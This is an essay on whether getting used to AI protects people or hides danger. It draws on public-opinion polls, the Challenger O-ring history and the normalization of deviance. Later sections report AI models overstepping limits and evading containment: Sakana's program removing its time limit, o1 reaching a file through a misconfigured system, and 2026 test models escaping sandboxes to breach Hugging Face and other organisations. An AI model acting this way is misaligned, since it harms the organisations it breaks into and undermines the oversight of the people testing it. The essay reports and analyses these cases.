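People sometimes react badly to a release for reasons other than the quality of the model. Demand for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, overloaded the company's servers. Much of the anger was about the resulting error messages, and many of the same users admired what the model could do.

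The largest change in any topic followed the release of GPT-4o in 2024, when the share of posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points. OpenAI had demonstrated a model that could hold a natural spoken conversation and see through a camera. Users got the text version first and complained about having to wait for the rest, although no one could have had such a spoken conversation a few weeks earlier.

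#### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after long-running rumours that it would be artificial general intelligence or a big step towards it. In *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, Read called it "a pretty normal upgrade". Many users seemed bored or annoyed, much as they are when Facebook changes its layout. One Reddit user wrote in a popular post that they were "a lot less concerned" about superintelligence and other disaster scenarios.

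Other users grieved for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed at the same time, and found GPT-5 cold. One wrote that the old model had helped with anxiety and depression and "had this warmth and understanding that felt... human." OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back.

Dai and colleagues measured how much of the anger came from this second group. In the week after the release, r/ChatGPT received about 700 posts a day instead of the usual 125, and 27% of them made one of three kinds of complaint about GPT-5. At least 30% of these complaints involved emotional involvement with ChatGPT. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues had reported that under 2% of messages to ChatGPT were about companionship or emotional matters. The two percentages measure different things, since people complain about what matters to them rather than what they do most, but together they show that a use accounting for few messages can still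 account for many of the complaints.

GPT-5 disappointed some people because they had expected too much of it, and others because they had got so used to the old model that its removal felt like a loss. We would expect the second reaction once a technology is an ordinary part of someone's life. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the complaints subsided after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, although users seemed calmer rather than enthusiastic.

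The user who became less concerned about superintelligence was drawing a strong conclusion from one release. AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad only weeks earlier, and within a year one had disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Reddit's enthusiasts were disappointed because the rumours had led them to expect too much of one product. Their disappointment was poor evidence about the pace of AI, which careful forecasters that summer turned out to have underestimated.

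The industry has also made mistakes, mostly about how people behave. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", because people keep using the same tools in the same way. In *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time*, Wright (2026) suspects that Altman's remark was partly a sales pitch, but agrees with Vinsel that most people change their habits slowly.

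The general public, by contrast, seems to have been surprised by how fast AI has developed. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Hindsight bias should make people reluctant to admit this, so the true share may be higher.

### Concern

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

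| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, about when the Swiss were becoming warier, and has hardly changed since, even as the technology improved. If people's worry wore off with exposure, we would expect concern to have fallen. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

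Although overall concern has held steady since 2023, it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Something like adaptation may have happened in the older group, but young adults have become more worried even though they use AI the most. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those 50 and older, and adults under 30 were the most likely to think AI would harm society and themselves.

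People may judge how useful chatbots are to them separately from how AI will affect society. Three in ten Americans told Gottfried and colleagues that chatbots make them more productive, and only 5% said less productive. But 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years, and Pew found that the share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Someone who finds a chatbot useful can still fear for their job, and using it every day doesn't settle whether that fear is justified.

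Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% thought so and 2% thought it was moving too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% thought it was moving too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) also found a majority, though 21% of the adults it polled had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the midterm elections. People who think AI is moving too fast still notice that it is changing.

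### Where and for whom AI became routine

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Yet American workers also use AI more. The St. Louis Fed (2026) reports that 43% of them used it for their jobs, against an average of 32% in the European countries it surveyed. The surveys are separate, and no one has shown what causes the difference in concern, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people fear AI until they get to use it. Opinion also varies within countries. In Switzerland, French speakers were less accepting of AI than German speakers, and between the two surveys they became significantly less accepting of it in medicine.

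Occupation may matter more than nationality. Of the studies here, only *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed the same people over time, tracking 17 Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025. The painters resisted AI at first, then adopted it for practical reasons, often because their peers had. They later reconsidered what it meant to be a painter, and their worries about copyright and creative work grew as the tools spread. Only 13 of them took part to the end, so the study gives a detailed picture of just a few careers. It suggests that a tool can become routine in someone's work without the person becoming indifferent to it.

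Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI for a living, took a few weeks off for his wedding in 2026 and found it easy not to think about AI. He used it to search and to make a seating chart. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), he calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and asks what percentage of Americans will care that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT, reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in a single day, so they weren't reacting to that release.

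People who were worried about their careers may have been more likely to answer, and the question was about job prospects, not whether AI still amazed them. A mathematician could use a chatbot every morning without a second thought and still give the pessimistic answer. The survey does show, however, that some people revised their plans within months because of AI. Lambert's wedding guests had no reason to revise theirs, since the proof changed nothing about their day, but it may have taken away the kind of problem that a postdoctoral researcher was hoping to build a career on.

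## The argument that fast normalization protects people

The mathematicians who thought their careers were in doubt in 2026 presumably had a more anxious year than Lambert's wedding guests. If such anxiety comes from encountering something strange, people might be better off getting used to new technologies as fast as they can. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. Sudden novelty distresses people and takes up their attention.
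2. Familiarity reduces the distress and frees the attention.
3. People can judge a familiar technology by their own experience of it, so they depend less on hype and fear.
4. So people who get used to new technologies quickly live better and decide better during rapid change.

### Distress and familiarity

Uncertainty can be more stressful than bad news. In 2016, Archy de Berker and colleagues at University College London had 45 volunteers play a computer game in which they guessed whether a snake was hiding under a rock, and received a painful electric shock whenever there was one. The volunteers were most stressed when the chance of a shock was 50%, and less stressed when it was certain. A new technology is also hard to predict, though it seldom causes physical pain. Rehn (2026), a professor of innovation in Denmark, writes that every new system also demands attention, learning and "constant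 recalibration".

But much of the distress a technology causes has little to do with its novelty. A translator who loses her clients to a chatbot won't get them back by becoming familiar with it. The mathematicians, too, were worried about jobs. Novelty can also be a pleasure, as it was for Fanny Kemble on the locomotive, and that pleasure fades along with any fear.

Technical change doesn't always make people unhappy, either. Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella (2025) followed German workers from 2000 to 2020 and found no clear fall in average wellbeing or mental health in the occupations most exposed to AI. When they measured exposure by workers' own reports, they found small drops in satisfaction with life and work. The data end two years before ChatGPT, so they show how people coped with a much slower change.

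There is better evidence that familiarity makes people like things more. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed made-up words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces to people up to 25 times each, and people preferred the ones they had seen more often. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of more than 200 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. People learned nothing good about a character by seeing it 25 times, so the effect may calm people without making them better informed.

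Most of the things in those experiments were harmless and fairly neutral. Philip Brickman and colleagues reported in 1972 that repeated exposure made people like things less if they had disliked them at the start. The residents of Oklahoma City became less tolerant of sonic booms, and people often adapt only partly to lasting changes in their lives. Familiarity probably helps most when people are only mildly wary and the technology causes them no problems.

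### Learning from experience

Some evidence suggests that contact with a technology makes people less fearful of it. BikePGH, an advocacy group in Pittsburgh, ran a survey in 2017, when companies were testing self-driving cars in the city. Respondents who had encountered one of the cars while walking or cycling expected greater safety benefits from them than those who had not. The encounters may have corrected exaggerated fears, but the survey can't show that they caused the difference, and a more favourable opinion isn't necessarily more accurate.

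People can also use a tool for hours and still be wrong about what it does for them. In early 2025 the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated a 20% cut, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The programmers' mistake is still instructive, because they were experts judging their own work, and using the tools had barely changed their minds.

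People learn more from experience when mistakes are obvious. Someone whose chatbot writes a program that crashes finds out at once, but someone who gets plausible, wrong advice about a rare illness may never know. Rare failures are hard to learn about from experience even when they are obvious. If a machine fails with probability p each time, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So a passenger who has taken 1,000 robotaxi rides without a crash can be fairly confident only that crashes happen less than about once in 333 rides, which would still be an appalling record. To find out whether robotaxis are safer than that, the passenger needs the company's accident statistics, which are just as available to someone who has never taken a ride.

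### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman makes the best-known version of the protective argument in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025. A technological singularity usually means a time when machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Altman thinks this takeoff has begun and has been less weird than one would expect. People who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he writes, where "table stakes" means the least that anyone expects. He thinks people can adapt to almost anything and that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

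His main reason is the shape of exponential growth, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Suppose a technology doubles every year and its level is now 100. Five years ago it was about 3, and in five years it will be 3,200. People at 3,200 will look back at 100 and see a flat line again, which is why the future can look impossible from here and ordinary once they arrive. But the past looks flat from every point on the curve, so no one can tell from a flat past whether the next five years will be manageable.

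Altman also expects progress to accelerate, and this fits badly with the rest of his argument. In the moving-baseline model described earlier, people become more surprised if the doubling speeds up. Altman imagines AI doing a decade's research in a year, or even a month. For that to feel no stranger than the last few years, people would have to adjust faster too. He points out that people found new jobs after the industrial revolution, but they had generations to do it.

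His essay is mostly about how the change will feel, and he doesn't claim that getting used to AI makes it safe. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, and he wants researchers to solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want) before companies make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

Altman also runs a company that benefits if people stay calm. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (fasterplease), the policy writer James Pethokoukis guesses that Altman was responding to a Pew finding that 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (thezvi), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people are used to AI only in the sense that they have found ways to mostly ignore it. He thinks they take the easiest benefits and don't notice how much more the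 models could do for them.

Thirteen months after the essay, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) disagree with him in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They write that days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brian Jackson, a research director at a technology advisory firm, told Fortune (2026) that the incident didn't prove AI had become an independent intelligence.

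Whatever the incident proved, years of using chatbots hadn't prepared people to judge it. Lambert writes that many people had heard of it and brought it up, but didn't know what to make of it. They could tell from experience whether ChatGPT was good at planning a holiday, but that experience didn't help here.

### "AI as normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the common picture of it as something like a separate species. They mean the title as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for treating AI as a tool that people can and should control.

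They predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing products and adopting them. A laboratory might take a year to produce a model that reads X-rays well. A company then has to turn it into a product that works with hospital records, and hospitals have to buy it, train staff and decide who is responsible for errors. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't bring equally fast social change.

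This claim is about how slowly AI spreads, not how calm people are about it. It partly supports the argument that fast normalization protects people, since slow diffusion would give them more time to adjust.

The word "normal" misled many readers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (September 2025) explained that they did not mean mundane or predictable, and that their point was not "nothing to see here, move along". They thought "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it wouldn't have conveyed that they opposed the idea that AI is exceptional.

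Narayanan and Kapoor think the social effects of powerful technologies are especially hard to predict. Chatbots used as companions and the delusions called "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many had predicted, did not happen. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo forecast the next five years of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call his forecast eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about even the direction of the social effects, as Kokotajlo conceded. If they are right, what people learn from using AI today is a poor guide to its effects in a few years, which weakens the case for relying on experience.

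Narayanan and Kapoor are more reassuring about where the risks arise. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to intervene. The Hugging Face break-in is hard to reconcile with this view, because the models did it during a test inside OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving a model tools in a badly sealed environment is a kind of deployment, but then deployment can begin before anyone outside the company can intervene.

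*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that slow diffusion limits AI's effect on jobs but does little against misuse, because an attacker needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI. The paper doesn't treat a smooth transition as the default, and it raises concerns about poorly defended hospitals, schools and power grids.

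They recommend protecting people through resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms spread between computers on the early internet and teenagers could take down major websites, engineers responded with better browsers, faster patches and rewards for reporting flaws. Merely getting used to the internet did not make users safer from worms.

#### Watters's objection

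In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Watters (2026) objects to the word "normal." In a talk on November 23, she argued that calling AI normal places it in a story where technology always moves in one direction, called progress, and people can only go along. "We have no choice, they tell us," she said. "They're wrong. We do." She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that scientists and engineers present themselves as neutral agents of progress while serving the companies and government agencies that pay them. Who gets to say what is normal is therefore a question of power.

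Part of Watters's criticism doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She takes "normal" to mean mainstream and mundane, a meaning they had expressly rejected a year earlier, and they also reject the idea that technology determines its own course. She concedes that her reading may be unfair and that their views may have changed. But they aren't neutral about adoption. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion", which would be little help to people who want their school to do without AI.

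Readers may also take "normal" as Watters does, whatever the people using it intend. Bear and Knobe's experiments suggest that people's idea of the normal mixes what is common with what is good, so calling AI normal could make refusing it seem odd, though nobody seems to have tested this. Refusal may already have been unpopular in education. In *Refusing Educational Technology*, Shah, He and colleagues (2026) argue that optimism is the default in the field, even among people who worry that technology can worsen inequality, and that few see refusal as a legitimate response. If that was also true of earlier technologies, as they suggest, the phrase "normal technology" can't be the main reason refusal is unpopular there.

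### Whether there is time to adjust

The protective argument assumes that people can get used to one change before the next arrives. In *2026: The Last Normal Year*, Little (2026), a genealogist and pastor, defines a normal year as one that gives people time to do this, and he thinks 2026 may be the last. He notes that in February OpenAI's engineers reported using early versions of a coding model to find problems in the model's own training, which could shorten the wait for the next model.

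A small extension of the earlier model shows why the interval between changes matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that equally large changes arrive every T months and a person closes a fraction a of the remaining gap each month. Let L be the backlog the person still hasn't absorbed just before the next change. That change adds 1, and over the following T months the total shrinks to a fraction r = (1 − a)ᵀ of itself. Once the backlog settles, L = r(L + 1), so L = r/(1 − r).

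| Months between changes | Backlog when a = 0.5 | Backlog when a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Almost 0 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

With a year between changes, both people have almost fully adjusted when the next one comes. Halving the interval to six months makes the slower person's backlog nearly five times as large, while the faster person hardly notices. At three months, the slower person always has more than one whole change still to absorb. Similarly, the Spanish futurist Jariego (2026) thinks that a small minority adapts fast and gains an advantage, that technology already outpaces most people, and that faster change will increase inequality.

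How long people need to adjust also depends on what they have to change. Katherine Allen got over her fear of a driverless car in twenty minutes, but a student who chooses a profession commits several years to it. Little says he would now hesitate a good while before advising a student on that choice. A mathematics student could be used to AI by the end of the first week and still be training for a job that won't exist.

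People might instead get used to change itself. David Bray, a technology policy expert quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026), thinks there is no stable state to reach and that people have to adapt continuously. In the model, this practice would raise *a*. That is plausible for new software, since someone who has learned five chatbots probably learns a sixth faster. It is less plausible for changing careers, which takes money and years each time.

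### Whether calm means adjustment

People who are calm about AI may have adjusted to it, but they may also have stopped paying attention or had little contact with it, which Lambert thinks is true of most people. After unusual weather, people's bad mood lasted longer than their comments about it, so we can't tell from silence alone which explanation is right. In the United States, people aren't especially calm, since concern about AI has stayed high while use has grown.

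Experts disagree about how well people will cope with AI. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) draws on a survey run between December 2025 and February 2026, in which 386 of the more than 4,000 experts invited answered at least some questions. Of those who responded, 10% expected most people to be very resilient in adjusting to AI's role in everyday life, 43% somewhat, 36% a little and 9% not at all (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*). The sample wasn't random, so these figures describe only the people who answered.

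Many of the experts also wrote that most people would passively accept AI's influence and so feel no need to be resilient. This makes the percentages hard to interpret, because experts might disagree about whether such a population is very resilient or not resilient at all.

In Zimmer, Wallach and colleagues' *The Essays*, Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, makes the collection's most confident case for adaptation. He argues that nobody can map out in advance how to handle a new technology, so people become resilient and wise mainly by living with it. They solve one problem, the solution creates another, and they solve that too. He expects AI to speed up this learning and bring out the best in people. Another contributor, the Estonian computer scientist Jaak Tepandi, agrees that people will adapt as they always have. But he thinks that although adaptation mostly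 made humanity stronger in the past, it may not this time.

Rehn thinks the most common response to overwhelming change is "cognitive triage", in which people narrow their attention, build routines and selectively stop thinking. He admits that this works disturbingly well. It reduces distress and frees attention, which are the benefits claimed for fast normalization, but people get them by giving up judgement. A manager may let AI write the emails, then the reports, then the reasons for decisions, until the job consists of approving the output of systems the manager no longer understands.

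Tauchnitz (2026), an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, separates the ability to keep functioning under pressure from the ability to judge the new conditions and change them. The evidence on familiarity concerns only the first ability. Agustin (2026), who works on responsible innovation, warns that people can easily mistake smooth performance for resilience. His example is aviation, where automation reduced pilots' routine mental work but also affected their readiness for anomalies.

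Routine performance therefore can't show whether people have adjusted. A better test is what they do when the system fails or gives bad advice. Researchers could give office workers who use AI every day a report with a serious error and see who finds it. They could then take the AI away for a day and see who can still do the work. If the calmest users did as well as the others, their calm would look more like adjustment than triage.

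Jackson (2026), who writes about attention and uncertainty, considers complacency the biggest danger of the coming years, but she doesn't expect it to last. She thinks people usually adopt a technology unthinkingly and later use it more deliberately. She points to universities returning to oral and handwritten exams. They began doing so only after students had been using chatbots for a few years, and the chatbots have kept improving since.

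## The argument that fast normalization hides danger

Universities could bring back handwritten exams a few years late without disaster. Other dangers may not allow such a delay, and people who worry about fast normalization think it makes the delay longer. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A technology becomes dangerous in small steps.
2. People judge each step against the one before, which they already think of as normal.
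3. When a step passes without disaster, they take this as proof that it was safe.
4. So no step prompts a response, even if the whole change would have caused an outcry had it come at once.

The best-documented case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

### The O-rings

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and putty was meant to keep hot gas away from both. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected gas to touch the rings. In a 1977 test the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, which could leave the backup ring useless. Two years later, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space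 Flight Center called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable", but NASA still flew the shuttle with it.

| Flight | What inspectors found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, noted that a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a test, and kept flying |
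| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot beyond primary rings and the first heat damage to a secondary ring, after the coldest launch so far (53 °F) | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its secondary ring was eroded too | Imposed a formal "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight |

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette. Each safe return made the next launch look safer than it was. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, after 24 safe ones. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as Feynman estimated, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. If it was 1 in 100,000, as NASA's management claimed, 24 safe flights were almost certain. The safe flights were therefore only weak evidence for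 choosing between the two estimates, even though one was a thousand times the other.

Managers accepted increasing amounts of damage, but the damage did not grow steadily, as the first premise would suggest. Challenger's fatal leak was in a joint between two segments, and the deepest erosion anyone had found in such a joint dated from 1981. (The 0.171 inches was in a different joint, at the nozzle.) Damage did become more frequent, partly because of a safety check. Technicians tested the seals with compressed air, which could blow holes in the putty. As they raised the pressure, the share of flights with erosion or escaping gas at the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew that the test could be contributing.

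#### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually accepts departures from its own safety standards because nothing has yet gone badly wrong. Vaughan's *System Effects* argues that each decision made sense to the people making it. A damaged flight was often followed by one with little or no damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst damage happened in circumstances so unusual that they didn't expect a repeat. Once erosion was frequent, it seemed normal for the machine. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* also describes repeated fixes that seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

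Vaughan also blames pressure to keep to the launch schedule and what she calls structural secrecy. Senior officials relied on project engineers to interpret the erosion, and long analyses could be shortened as they moved up the hierarchy, so officials could miss the danger without anyone hiding it. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing became a single page that did not mention temperature. NASA stopped flying for dangers it considered clear, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying with ambiguous ones. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia to another familiar problem, foam that broke off during launch.

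#### Choices and warnings

Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that Vaughan makes the Challenger disaster sound like a routine mistake that nobody could have prevented. He argues that people made choices. NASA picked the cheapest booster, although Thiokol's proposal ranked last of four on engineering. Senior officials cut the safety staff. On the night before the launch, managers overruled engineers who wanted to wait for warmer weather, and nobody told the crew. He also repeats Feynman's comparison with a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all.

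Allinson overstates Vaughan's fatalism, at least in her later writing, where she says that both shuttle accidents might have been prevented. But he is right that some people never got used to the erosion. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a failure could kill people. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought they should ship no more motors until they had fixed the joint, and told the Commission that he had said so, but "not to the right people". The fourth premise therefore fits Challenger badly, because several steps did prompt a response, which people with more authority overrode.

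Bad analysis, which can happen without anyone being used to a risk, also hid the danger. The night before the launch, the managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four flights at 63 °F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66 °F or above. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about once in 300 times. The forecast for Challenger was far colder than any of those four.

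Challenger and Columbia are famous because they ended in disaster. Other organisations presumably tolerate departures from their standards for decades without harm, and are rarely written about. So the two cases show how normalization can hide a danger, but not how often it does.

### Smoke without an alarm

People can also ignore a danger they find alarming. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student in a group of three had decided independently,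 with a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have reported it 98% of the time.

Yudkowsky thinks people who see signs of a fire hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, but an alarm lets everyone react at once without embarrassment. He argues that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence, so people who wait for a signal that everyone accepts will wait too long.

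His argument depends on each person thinking that the others are calm. It doesn't depend on normalization, since people sat there even though the smoke was new to them and frightening. It is harder to believe that others are calm about AI in 2026, when pollsters report every year on how people feel about it, about half of American adults say they are more concerned than excited, and scientists who worry about it say so in public. Companies may still fail to act for a different reason, since a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors.

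#### Signs that stop being scary

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (September 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it." In 2010, he recalled, it seemed easy to name the warning signs of a dangerous AI: it would lie to users, do things its makers neither programmed nor wanted, edit its own code or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, he wrote, AI systems had done all of these and almost nobody was frightened.

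He gave two recent examples. A program that the Japanese company Sakana had built to do research on its own removed the time limit its makers had set. OpenAI's model o1, during a hacking test in which the target file was inaccessible by mistake, used a misconfigured part of the system to reach it. Both cases sound less alarming once explained. Jimmy Koppel, who examined the Sakana case, pointed out that the program's coding tool shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. The error was that time had run out, so the model removed the limit. In the other case, the testers had asked o1 to hack.

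Perhaps the signs were badly chosen. "Edits its own code" describes an action that can be trivial or catastrophic, and the old lists included it without specifying which kind counted. Alexander partly agrees. He thinks it would have been silly to conclude in the 1960s that ELIZA was intelligent, and he can't say that people are wrong to be unconcerned about Sakana. But he worries that every case will have some explanation, which makes it hard to draw a red line anywhere. He imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to escape and treats these attempts as one more job for the cybersecurity department.

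As with chess, an objection carries more weight if people raised it beforehand. Anyone who dismissed the 2024 cases because the behaviour was harmless and stayed inside the test implied that harmful behaviour, or behaviour that reached outside the test, would be worse.

### The break-ins of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, was the first of several. Within weeks, Anthropic revealed that its own models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked other companies (MediaPost, *Google*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in that month, and in October it disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies.

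Explanations followed, as Alexander would have expected. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, attributed the incidents to flaws in the evaluations rather than to rogue models. Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, noted that nobody had told OpenAI's models not to hack a company to cheat on a benchmark. As her title suggests, she did not find this reassuring. An explanation can make an incident more worrying if the same conditions are likely to occur again.

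Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) attributed the break-ins to both the test environment and the models' behaviour. According to the assessment, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A better test environment would have prevented the break-ins, but it would not have corrected the models' tendency to discount such evidence.

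#### Whether attention faded

If people were getting used to break-ins, each new one should have drawn less attention than the last. Nobody seems to have published a count of the coverage, so this remains untested. The available articles suggest that repetition increased attention, at least at first. On August 8, TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* treated the number of incidents as the news. Later that month, Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that AI laboratories and security firms were reconsidering how they test advanced models. A few headlines can't establish a trend, and a proper count would have to allow for how serious each incident was, since a later break-in might get less coverage simply because it did less damage.

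The wider public reaction is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

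So people could still react after nearly four years of familiarity with chatbots. But the surge followed one man's resignation, about two months after the first break-in. This fits the smoke-filled room experiment, where people wait until somebody else stands up. Alternatively, the break-ins may have already worried people, and Coxon's resignation may have given reporters a reason to write about their worry. A response can also be inadequate. NASA responded to the erosion with reviews, tests and a task force, but it kept launching.

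### Whether AI advances in steps

The first premise would fail if AI improved in sudden jumps, because people would then notice the change. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested whether AI improves this way at ordinary work. They gave 41 language models examples of more than 6,000 tasks that American workers do at least partly in text, and collected over 60,000 ratings of the answers from people with experience of the job. An answer passed if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

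The researchers then looked at how a model's success rate changes with the time a task takes a person. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, a modest improvement can take a model from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding, which they call a crashing wave. If success falls gently, the same improvement raises performance a little on every task, which they call a rising tide. They found a gentle decline, with the success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower for a task that takes ten times as long.

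Suppose a new model does as well on ten-hour tasks as the old one did on one-hour tasks. With the slope in this study, the new model would complete a task 57% of the time if the old model completed it 50% of the time. With a slope ten times as steep, the new model would complete it 94% of the time.

Progress was gradual but quick. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88–97% on most of the tasks by 2030. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), an April summary of the work, contrasts this gradual progress with METR's finding that models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. METR mostly tested software and research tasks,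 so each result may be right for a different kind of work.

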